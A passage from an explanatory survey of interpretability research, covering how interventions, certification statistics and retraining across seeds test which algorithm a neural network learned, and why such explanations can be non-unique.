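| Similarity between the effects of small changes to the first and second number | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Share of the variation in correct-answer scores that remains among pairs the same distance apart | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy after deleting all but three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement should be high for the pizza network because averaging treats both numbers, a and b, alike. The second should be low because the network's scores depend on the distance between a and b. The third measurement comes from an intervention. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

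The second measurement uses only the network's outputs, but the tester has to record the scores, because the chosen answers alone show no difference between the two networks. So it is worth checking everything a model outputs before concluding that only an intervention can separate two mechanisms.

The architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Networks with ordinary learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had numbers arranged in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study.

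More recently, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In this account, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the only candidate in every group.

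In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded two of the original networks and examined groups of neurons that respond to the same circle. In the clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and looked nearly identical to those in the pizza network. They concluded that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

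This is good evidence against the original description of the clock network, but the differences in the table still need an explanation. The dispute is also partly about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same algorithm. The disc is evidence against the claim that a network adds angles, but both networks fit the weaker claim that a network combines evidence from several circles.

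### Counting months in a language model

Interchange interventions can settle a similar question in a larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, uses ordinary addition to answer questions like "What is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though its internal representations of the months form a circle, which suggests addition modulo 12.

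To show this, they took the part of the model's activations that carried the result of a month question and copied it into a plain addition prompt. Questions whose numbers add up to 9 and 21 made the model output different numbers, although the answer to both is September. If the model had already wrapped the result around to a month, both questions should have had the same effect. In over 60% of cases, the model output the predicted sum or exactly 100 more (such as 114 instead of 14), and it never output a month. Copying in the other direction also worked. When they copied activations from `6+8=` into a month question, the model output "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions.

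The method also located the source of some errors. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied the results of questions like this into addition prompts, the model output the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. The other cases are harder to interpret, because the copying could have failed or the model could have done something else on those questions.

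### A mechanism check for database queries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes making such interventions part of routine evaluation. Its example task is translating English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each request comes with a schema, which lists the names of the table and its columns, but the request uses synonyms of those names. For example, if the request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" and the schema has a table called `backup` with a column called `website`, the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`.

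They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model that had previously seen only children's stories. One copy saw the schema with every training example, and the other never saw a schema. They then tested both copies with and without schemas:

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Table and column names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
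| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The first row is a partial-input baseline. A model that had never seen a schema got 93.5% of the names right, although Habibi and colleagues say the synonyms ensure that nobody can write the correct query without the schema. The model had presumably learned which names usually go with which words.

For the mechanism check, they made 100 pairs of prompts. The clean prompt had the correct column name in its schema, and the corrupted prompt had a different word in its place. Let d be the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other word, and let Δ be the effect of the corruption:

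Δ = d(clean) − d(corrupted)

An item passes if it satisfies three rules:

- **Sensitivity:** |Δ| is at least 0.4, so changing the schema word changes the model's preference.
- **Recovery:** the researchers copy the schema word's vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this must reverse at least 90% of the change. If r(L) is the amount reversed at layer L, the condition is max r(L) / |Δ| ≥ 0.9.
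- **Reuse:** the layer that works for the most items overall must also reverse at least 90% of the change for this item.

Suppose d is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, so Δ is 1.5. If patching layer 1 raises d from 0.5 to 1.9, it reverses 1.4 of the 1.5 drop, or 93%. The item satisfies the first two rules, and it satisfies the third if layer 1 is the most common successful layer.

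The model trained with schemas passed the mechanism check on 76% of items and the other model on 59%, a gap of 17 points. The share of completely correct queries differed by even more, 22 points. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their check reveals a difference that accuracy does not, but they base this on name accuracy, which differed by only about 5 points.

The 59% is a bigger problem, because it means a model that had never seen a schema in training passed a check for a schema-reading mechanism on most items. A pass on one item therefore multiplies the odds that a model learned to use schemas by only 0.76/0.59, or about 1.3. The totals over 100 items probably reflect a real difference between these two models. But the paper doesn't give a pass rate that would show that a third model has the mechanism, and testing one model of each kind can't show how much the rate varies between training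 runs.

The rules themselves may explain why the 59% is so high. A language model may give a higher score to any word that has just appeared in its prompt, which would be enough to pass the sensitivity rule. That rule also ignores the sign of Δ, so a change in the wrong direction counts too. Recovery may then follow almost automatically. The two prompts differ only in the schema word, so replacing that word's vector before the first layer would turn the corrupted run into the clean run, whatever mechanism the model uses. Replacing it slightly later should still reverse much of the change. This explanation fits the results for the model trained with schemas, where the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes.

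The check separated the models best when the corrupted word was a synonym of the correct one. The pass rates were 55% and 25% with synonyms that had been column names in training, and 80% and 45% with other synonyms. With unrelated words, the rates differed by only 5 to 10 points. Each figure comes from 20 pairs.

The paper also reports different effect sizes in its text and its table. The average Δ was higher in the model trained with schemas, by 1.23 according to the text and 0.93 according to the table. For corruptions that mixed column names with unrelated words, the text gives a difference of 2.35 and the table 0.77. The pass rates don't have this problem.

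Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that someone needs to calibrate the thresholds on models whose mechanisms are known. A simpler test would be to change the column name in the schema and check whether the name in the model's query changes to match. This would directly test whether the model reads the schema, without access to its internals.

### What a finite number of interventions can certify

Habibi and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand. He and colleagues instead ask what evidence would certify a claim, and their minimum of log(1/α)/D\* trials came up earlier. The full definition of D\*, which they call the information distance, is:

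D\* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

- θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ stands for any mechanism that would make the claim false.
- a is one kind of trial the experimenter can run, such as giving the model a certain input or swapping a certain set of heads. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its possible outcomes under θ.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average log-likelihood ratio that one trial provides in favor of θ over θ′.
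- wₐ is the share of trials of kind a.

The minimum corresponds to the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum to the mix of trials that best rules it out.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components changes the model's answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. With α = 0.05, the minimum number of trials depends on the true rate:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of swaps |
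|---|---|
| 94% | 293 |
| 92% | about 1,260 |
| 91% | about 5,230 |

The nearest false alternative is a rate of exactly 90%. Halving the distance to it makes the test roughly four times as expensive.

The formula also shows why behavioral tests could not distinguish He and colleagues' feedback network from their one-way chain. The output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both, so if trials consist only of setting the input and reading the output, every KL term is zero, and so is D\*.

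Whether a tester needs to look inside the two networks depends on what the tester is allowed to do. Their outputs are identical after two updates but clearly different after one, so a tester who could choose when to read the output would not need to look inside. However, He and colleagues prove that for any chosen delay, every network with feedback has a one-way counterpart that matches it at that delay.

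They also describe a test that comes close to the minimum cost when α is small. After each trial, the experimenter divides the likelihood of the data under a fixed mixture of possible mechanisms by their likelihood under the best-fitting mechanism that would make the claim false. The experimenter asserts the claim once this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The guarantee holds even though the experimenter checks the ratio after every trial and may change which trials to run.

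### Perfect accuracy with circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues then applied this to circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Every network was correct on all 64 possible sequences, so no test of their answers on these inputs could distinguish them.

To find out which of a network's six hidden units carried the running result, the researchers ran it on two different beginnings, a base and a donor. They then copied the values of some units from the donor run into the base run and let the network continue with a shared ending. For example, the base might start with `110` and the donor with `100`, and both might end with `010`. The full base sequence has three ones and the full donor sequence has two, so the swap succeeds if the network answers "even".

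The circuit size is the smallest number of units that succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four. Circuit size also varied among six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, five of which differed only in their random seed (differences between training runs also affect behavior). The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. All six were at least 98.9% accurate, but OpenAI's original needed three attention heads and the other five needed two.

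Two networks with different circuit sizes may still use the same algorithm, for example if one keeps a running result in two units and the other keeps it in three. Circuit size can also change when a success rate moves slightly across the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, one of the language models went from a circuit size of two to three and back to two during the second half of its training, because the success rate of its best pair of heads dipped from 95.8% to about 94% and then rose to 96.3%. Its accuracy on the task stayed at about 99% throughout.

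The usual way of testing circuits often accepts such near misses. Researchers measure candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report whether any circuit clears the threshold. When He and colleagues tried this on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points, and picking the best of a hundred or more candidates favors those that scored well by chance. He and colleagues' own test accepted no false claims in 3,600 attempts on these models, including attempts on claims that were false by half a percentage point.

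### Finding one set that works and ruling out the rest

For larger models, nobody knows the right answer in advance. He and colleagues therefore audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads that seemed to work and measured them on separate prompts. Before starting the real test on newly drawn prompts, they wrote down each claim, its candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need.

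They audited 223 claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than a certain percentage of the time" and certified 220. Each certification took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. Every certified set also cleared its threshold on a further sample. The three uncertified claims all had a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the most heavily tested sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. These claims may well be true, but 200,000 interventions each were not enough to show it.

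To show that some small set suffices, an experimenter needs to find only one that does. The amount of testing this takes depends on how far that set scores above the threshold, and bad candidates add little. Showing that no smaller set suffices takes much more testing because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. The minimum is the sum of the testing needed to rule out each one.

A model with half a billion parameters illustrates the difference. It has 336 attention heads, which make 56,280 pairs. These are the costs of certifying that recalling a capital takes exactly three heads, at a threshold of 90%:

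| Claim | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most three heads suffices | 100 |
| No single head suffices | 800 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 114,148 |

That is only about two interventions per pair, because most pairs almost never succeed and are quick to rule out.

Certifying the first kind of claim doesn't take much more testing when there are a huge number of sets to search. Some of the certified claims covered up to 10²⁶ possible sets. He and colleagues count evidence for a set only after the search has proposed it, so a lucky result during the search can't help it pass. The amount of extra testing depends on how early the search proposes a set that works, not on how many sets exist.

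### What a certified circuit leaves open

A certified circuit size shows how many components it takes to carry the information that determines the answer, but not whether those components run the intended algorithm. In the sentences about Mary and John, a model could pick the name that isn't the subject of "gave" or the name that appears only once. Both rules give the same answer for every base and donor sentence in the study, so a set of heads that carried the answer would pass the test whichever rule had produced it.

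An ordinary test could separate these two rules with a sentence like "John was thirsty. When John sat down, Mary gave a drink to". The first rule gives "John" and the second gives "Mary". When two rules give the same answer for every sentence, researchers have to swap an intermediate result inside the model for which the rules predict different outputs, as Feucht and colleagues did with 9 and 21. Even then, more than one explanation may fit the results of the swaps.

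## Comparing many models that pass the same test

Interventions can show how one trained network works, but not how easily the same training could have produced a network that works differently. A tester needs to know this because it determines the prior odds of each rival mechanism. One way to estimate those odds is to train the model many times and count how often each mechanism appears.

### Retraining with a different seed

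In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect underspecification, they train a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores, then test them all on out-of-distribution data.

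They look for three things in the out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. First, the spread should be large compared with the spread on the ordinary test. For example, when they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Second, the ordinary scores should not predict the OOD scores, because if they did, the models were not equivalent to begin with. Third, the models should differ systematically, by more than the noise of a small test set would explain.

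A simple epidemic model shows how such differences can exist between models that fit the data equally well. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.45 and D = 4 (0.45 − 0.25). Both pairs fit the early data, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second about 12%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined which pair their fitting procedure returned.

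Their medical example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds and tested the ten resulting models on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Scores varied more on these 287 images than on the standard test, and sampling noise would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). They also checked how closely two of the models' predicted probabilities matched how often patients had the disease. The two models looked almost identical on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on the new one.

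If a shortcut predicted the training labels better than the intended feature did, we would expect every run to learn the shortcut and fail in the same way. When runs fail differently, the training data probably didn't determine which mechanism each run learned.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known case in language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out examples, and on average two models gave the same answer on 93% of them.

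On HANS, whose sentence pairs expose shortcuts such as word overlap, the models were much less alike. These are the results for three kinds of pair in which the hypothesis does not follow:

| Premise → hypothesis | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
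| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50%. In the original HANS study, BERT scored 0% on the first kind of pair, which matches the lowest score here. Someone who trained BERT only once could therefore have reached quite different conclusions depending on the seed. Every run, however, failed on the passive sentences, probably because of something all the runs shared, such as the training data or the pretrained weights.

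Choosing the run with the best ordinary score does not solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. The MNLI scores did little to predict performance on HANS, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the HANS results. Even on ordinary data, the best run's lead may be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on another task. The runs in the top 15% on the validation set beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on the test set.

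The models' weights were more informative. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low training loss connects their weights. The groups nearly matched the split between models that did relatively well on HANS's word-overlap pairs and those that failed badly. This suggests that researchers might be able to predict OOD behavior from a model's internals, without any OOD data.

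### 270 bracket models

Li and colleagues set out to make such predictions in their bracket study, first posted in July 2025. Their 270 transformers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (the penalty on large weights). For each combination, they used five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, where the counting and nesting rules agree.

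The OOD strings all have equal totals but bad nesting, so the correct answer is always to reject. A counting model scores 0% and a nesting model 100%. A model that looks only at the first bracket scores about 55%, because about 55% of these strings start with a closing bracket. There were 90 models of each depth:

| Layers | Counting (exactly 0%) | First bracket (about 55%) | Close to nesting (at least 90%) |
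|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, and they did find clusters when they mapped the models by their OOD answers. But only three models rejected every OOD string, and about 130 of the 180 deeper models scored between 10% and 90%, so many of these evidently follow neither rule consistently.

The first-bracket rule would get only about 75% of ordinary strings right, because it accepts every properly nested string but also about half of those it should reject. The models in the first-bracket group must therefore do something else on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on OOD ones. Consistent with this, many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have passed through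 a first-bracket phase. All 18 models that kept the rule were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, since the rule that compares totals before checking the first bracket would give the same answers.

Depth strongly affected which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned toward it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models toward counting but two-layer models toward nesting. If weight decay favors simple rules, which rule is simpler depends on the network. The number of heads made no detectable difference.

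OOD accuracy also depended on chance. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could alter it by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the ordinary strings, so stopping training earlier or later could also change which rule a model learned.

### Predicting the rule from ordinary strings

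Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on ordinary strings. The model outputs its classification at a marker after the last bracket, where each head divides its attention among the preceding symbols. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that position. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40, a threshold of 0.3 separates the violations from the other positions.

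A head counts as hierarchical if some threshold separates the two kinds of position, in either direction, on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. There were two main types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise to the other positions.

Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings rejected more than half of the OOD strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

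Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models. The score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a random model from the nesting cluster above a random model from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. In the second column, the predictor was not trained on any model with the same combination of depth and weight decay as the test model.

| Predictor | Familiar settings | New settings |
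|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, training details predicted behavior better than the internals alone, but the internals still added information. When models with the same depth and weight decay behaved differently, those with a hierarchical head tended to score higher on OOD strings. For new settings, training details predicted barely better than chance, while the internals remained useful. In both columns, the five general statistics did slightly better than the interpretable pattern. These statistics include the size of the largest attention weight and the average position that a head attends to, and calculating them requires no knowledge of nesting.

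### Heads that work against the rule they predict

An attention head can be a sign of nesting without helping the model check it. To test whether the heads helped, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. On out-of-distribution strings, models with violation-detecting heads became less accurate, as expected if they needed those heads. But models with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so their original attention patterns had made them follow the nesting rule less often.

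This may be because OOD strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never a violation and a sign-matching head attends to positions without violations. If the head spread its attention evenly, it would attend to the violations too. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay makes the heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers.

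The result is less paradoxical given how the researchers classified the heads. The reversal appeared when they used behavior on OOD strings. When they used behavior on ordinary strings, as they did for the main predictions, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favored violations on OOD strings, so the two methods give different sets of heads. The basic point still holds, because heads classified on OOD strings also predicted nesting, with 94% precision.

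### Question-formation models

Li and colleagues repeated the study with a task from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which studied how training data affects the choice of rule. The model turns a statement into a question, and it can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", because the first auxiliary is also the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions use only sentences for which the two rules agree.

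Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several datasets, and every model got perfect scores on ordinary questions. Sentences the model only had to copy could determine which rule it learned for questions. When none of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule. When all the copied sentences had one, most models learned it. When only some did, the runs that stabilized ended with accuracy near either 0% or 100% on out-of-distribution questions.

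Li and colleagues examined 79 models of this kind, which differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 59 models that had such a head, 76% followed the correct rule on OOD sentences. This is weaker evidence that the heads matter than it sounds, because the published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models (67%) followed the correct rule, including about 8 of the 20 without such a head. Ablating the heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models may not use these heads at all, or other components may take over when they are removed.

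### Predicting whether one answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly contrary conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied mainly one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct. The best predictors were internal features that help cause the answer.

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows:

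1. On ordinary prompts, use interchange interventions to find the activations that hold an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy those activations into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the copied value has the effect that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. The more often it does, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

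They compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores have the same meaning as those for the bracket models, with 0.5 as chance. In the second task, the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

| Predictor | Prices, ordinary | Prices, new currency format | Names, ordinary | Names, another language |
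|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe at end of prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary price questions, but it got much worse when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation had the highest score in eight of ten out-of-distribution settings across five tasks, but it requires a good hypothesis about the algorithm. Researchers know little about the mechanism behind answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, beyond the answer format, and on ordinary MMLU questions the model's confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation.

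The method also assumes that the mechanism behind the correct answers is the intended one. Suppose we applied it to a bracket model that counts. On ordinary strings, we would find activations that record whether the totals match. For `))((`, copying those activations would reliably produce "accept", so the method would predict that the model's wrong answer is correct. The method can detect when a model departs from its usual procedure, but not whether that procedure is right.

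### Whether the two results conflict

Li and colleagues predict which rule a model will follow, using only ordinary inputs and a population of similar models. Huang and colleagues instead predict whether one model's answer to a particular OOD input is correct, and they need to run the model on that input first. Their method could help flag doubtful answers during use, but testers cannot use it to predict what a model will do with inputs nobody has collected.

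The findings are compatible. The question-formation heads predict behavior to some extent, although ablating them does almost nothing, so a feature can be informative without having a measurable causal effect. Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Causal features were still the best predictors in most of their tests.

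*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the bracket task, challenges the idea that only causal interventions can explain a model's behavior. Li and colleagues go further and treat prediction as a goal in its own right. They compare this to genetics, where researchers can usefully link red hair to the effects of painkillers before they know the cause.

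Predicting from a correlation seems reasonable when the new model comes from the same population as the models that established it. If the training changes, the correlation may not hold. The training settings were the best predictor for familiar models but nearly useless for new combinations. Attention patterns predicted the new combinations better, though they also lost accuracy. Prediction is also a poor guide to changing a model, which requires a causal account. Someone who wanted a counting model might remove the sign-matching heads because they correlate with nesting, but the model would then probably follow the nesting rule more closely.

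### Models that nobody can retrain hundreds of times

Li and colleagues could train hundreds of bracket models with little compute because each has at most about 150,000 weights, but no developer can train a frontier model hundreds of times. They also expect their approach to be harder to use on larger models, because individual heads matter less there. They expect random variation to matter less in larger models too, though not to disappear.

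The substitute for full retraining that takes the least compute is to repeat only the fine-tuning, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT. This can show whether fine-tuning the same pretrained model repeatedly produces different mechanisms, but it misses variation from pretraining, which D'Amour and colleagues found to be substantial.

Another option is to repeat the whole training process with smaller models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, and finds that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is reassuring about the measures it tracked, but McCoy and colleagues also saw stable benchmark scores on MNLI. To learn about mechanisms, researchers would have to test these models on inputs that distinguish one mechanism from another.

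Ten runs is also a small sample. If all ten learn the intended rule, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would learn another rule is about 26%. This bound applies to models of the size tested and may not hold for larger ones.

Developers can also use checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run. Qin and colleagues saved one every 2,000 steps and measured instability as the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

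instability = (1/T) × Σ |accuracy(t) − accuracy(t − 1)|

where T is the number of changes from one checkpoint to the next. If OOD accuracy goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, the three changes average about 0.57. Some runs swung like this while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed flat. A developer who sees such swings knows that training has not settled on one rule, and that the final model's behavior depends partly on when training stopped. Steady OOD accuracy is harder to interpret, because another seed might have settled on the other rule. Checkpoints from one run share a seed and a history, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent models.

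Recent results on predicting a single large model's behavior from its internals are discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

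## How evidence from inside a model can mislead

An explanation of a model's internals can pass every check and still be wrong, because the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. A model can pass a held-out test with the wrong procedure for the same reason. Researchers usually stop once they find an explanation that fits, so they seldom learn how many others also fit.

### Counting the explanations that fit

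Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They treat an explanation as an algorithm (the "what") plus the units that carry it out (the "where"). Researchers can look for these in either order:

- **Where, then what:** find a circuit that reproduces the behavior on its own, then work out what each of its units computes.
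- **What, then where:** start with a candidate algorithm, then look for units that hold its variables, using interchange interventions to check the match.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both are true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

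| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tested these two algorithms with interchange interventions, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. They also started from circuits instead, and found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR without the rest. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

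One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, suppose a unit adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "A or B" if you count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if you count only activations above 1.5. Either interpretation is acceptable if the later units can be interpreted in a way that fits with it.

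The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't help much, because there was no single simplest one.

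These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with spare units could hold the same value in both places, and then both explanations would be right. It is harder to argue that both are right when two different algorithms match the same network. Real tasks also have far more than four possible inputs, and the additional inputs should rule out some explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

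They also ask whether it matters which explanation is right. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, someone who just wants to predict or control a model needs to choose between explanations only when those explanations disagree about inputs or interventions that nobody has tried.

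### Mappings that can fit almost any algorithm

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a variable that is spread over many units. DAS trains a map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Because the map is trained to make these swaps produce the outputs predicted by a hypothesized algorithm, a map that is too flexible can produce a match even when the network doesn't implement that algorithm.

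Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
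4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gets the task right.

The small network from earlier that adds three numbers shows how such a match can arise. It adds the first two numbers first, but suppose a tester claims that it adds the second and third first. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the donor is 4, 5, 9, so the tester's algorithm predicts that swapping in the donor's partial sum will give 1 + 14 = 15. By the second assumption, the activations of a whole layer identify the input, so a flexible map can work like a lookup table. It maps the donor's activations to 14 in the coordinate for "second plus third". After the swap, it converts the coordinates into otherwise unused activations from which the later layers produce 15. The swap succeeds even though the network never computes that partial sum.

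The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. A map trained on limited data might not work on new inputs, so they trained maps on language models from the Pythia family and scored them on held-out swaps. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had one yes-or-no variable for the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them. The match was perfect for untrained models, whose weights were still random.

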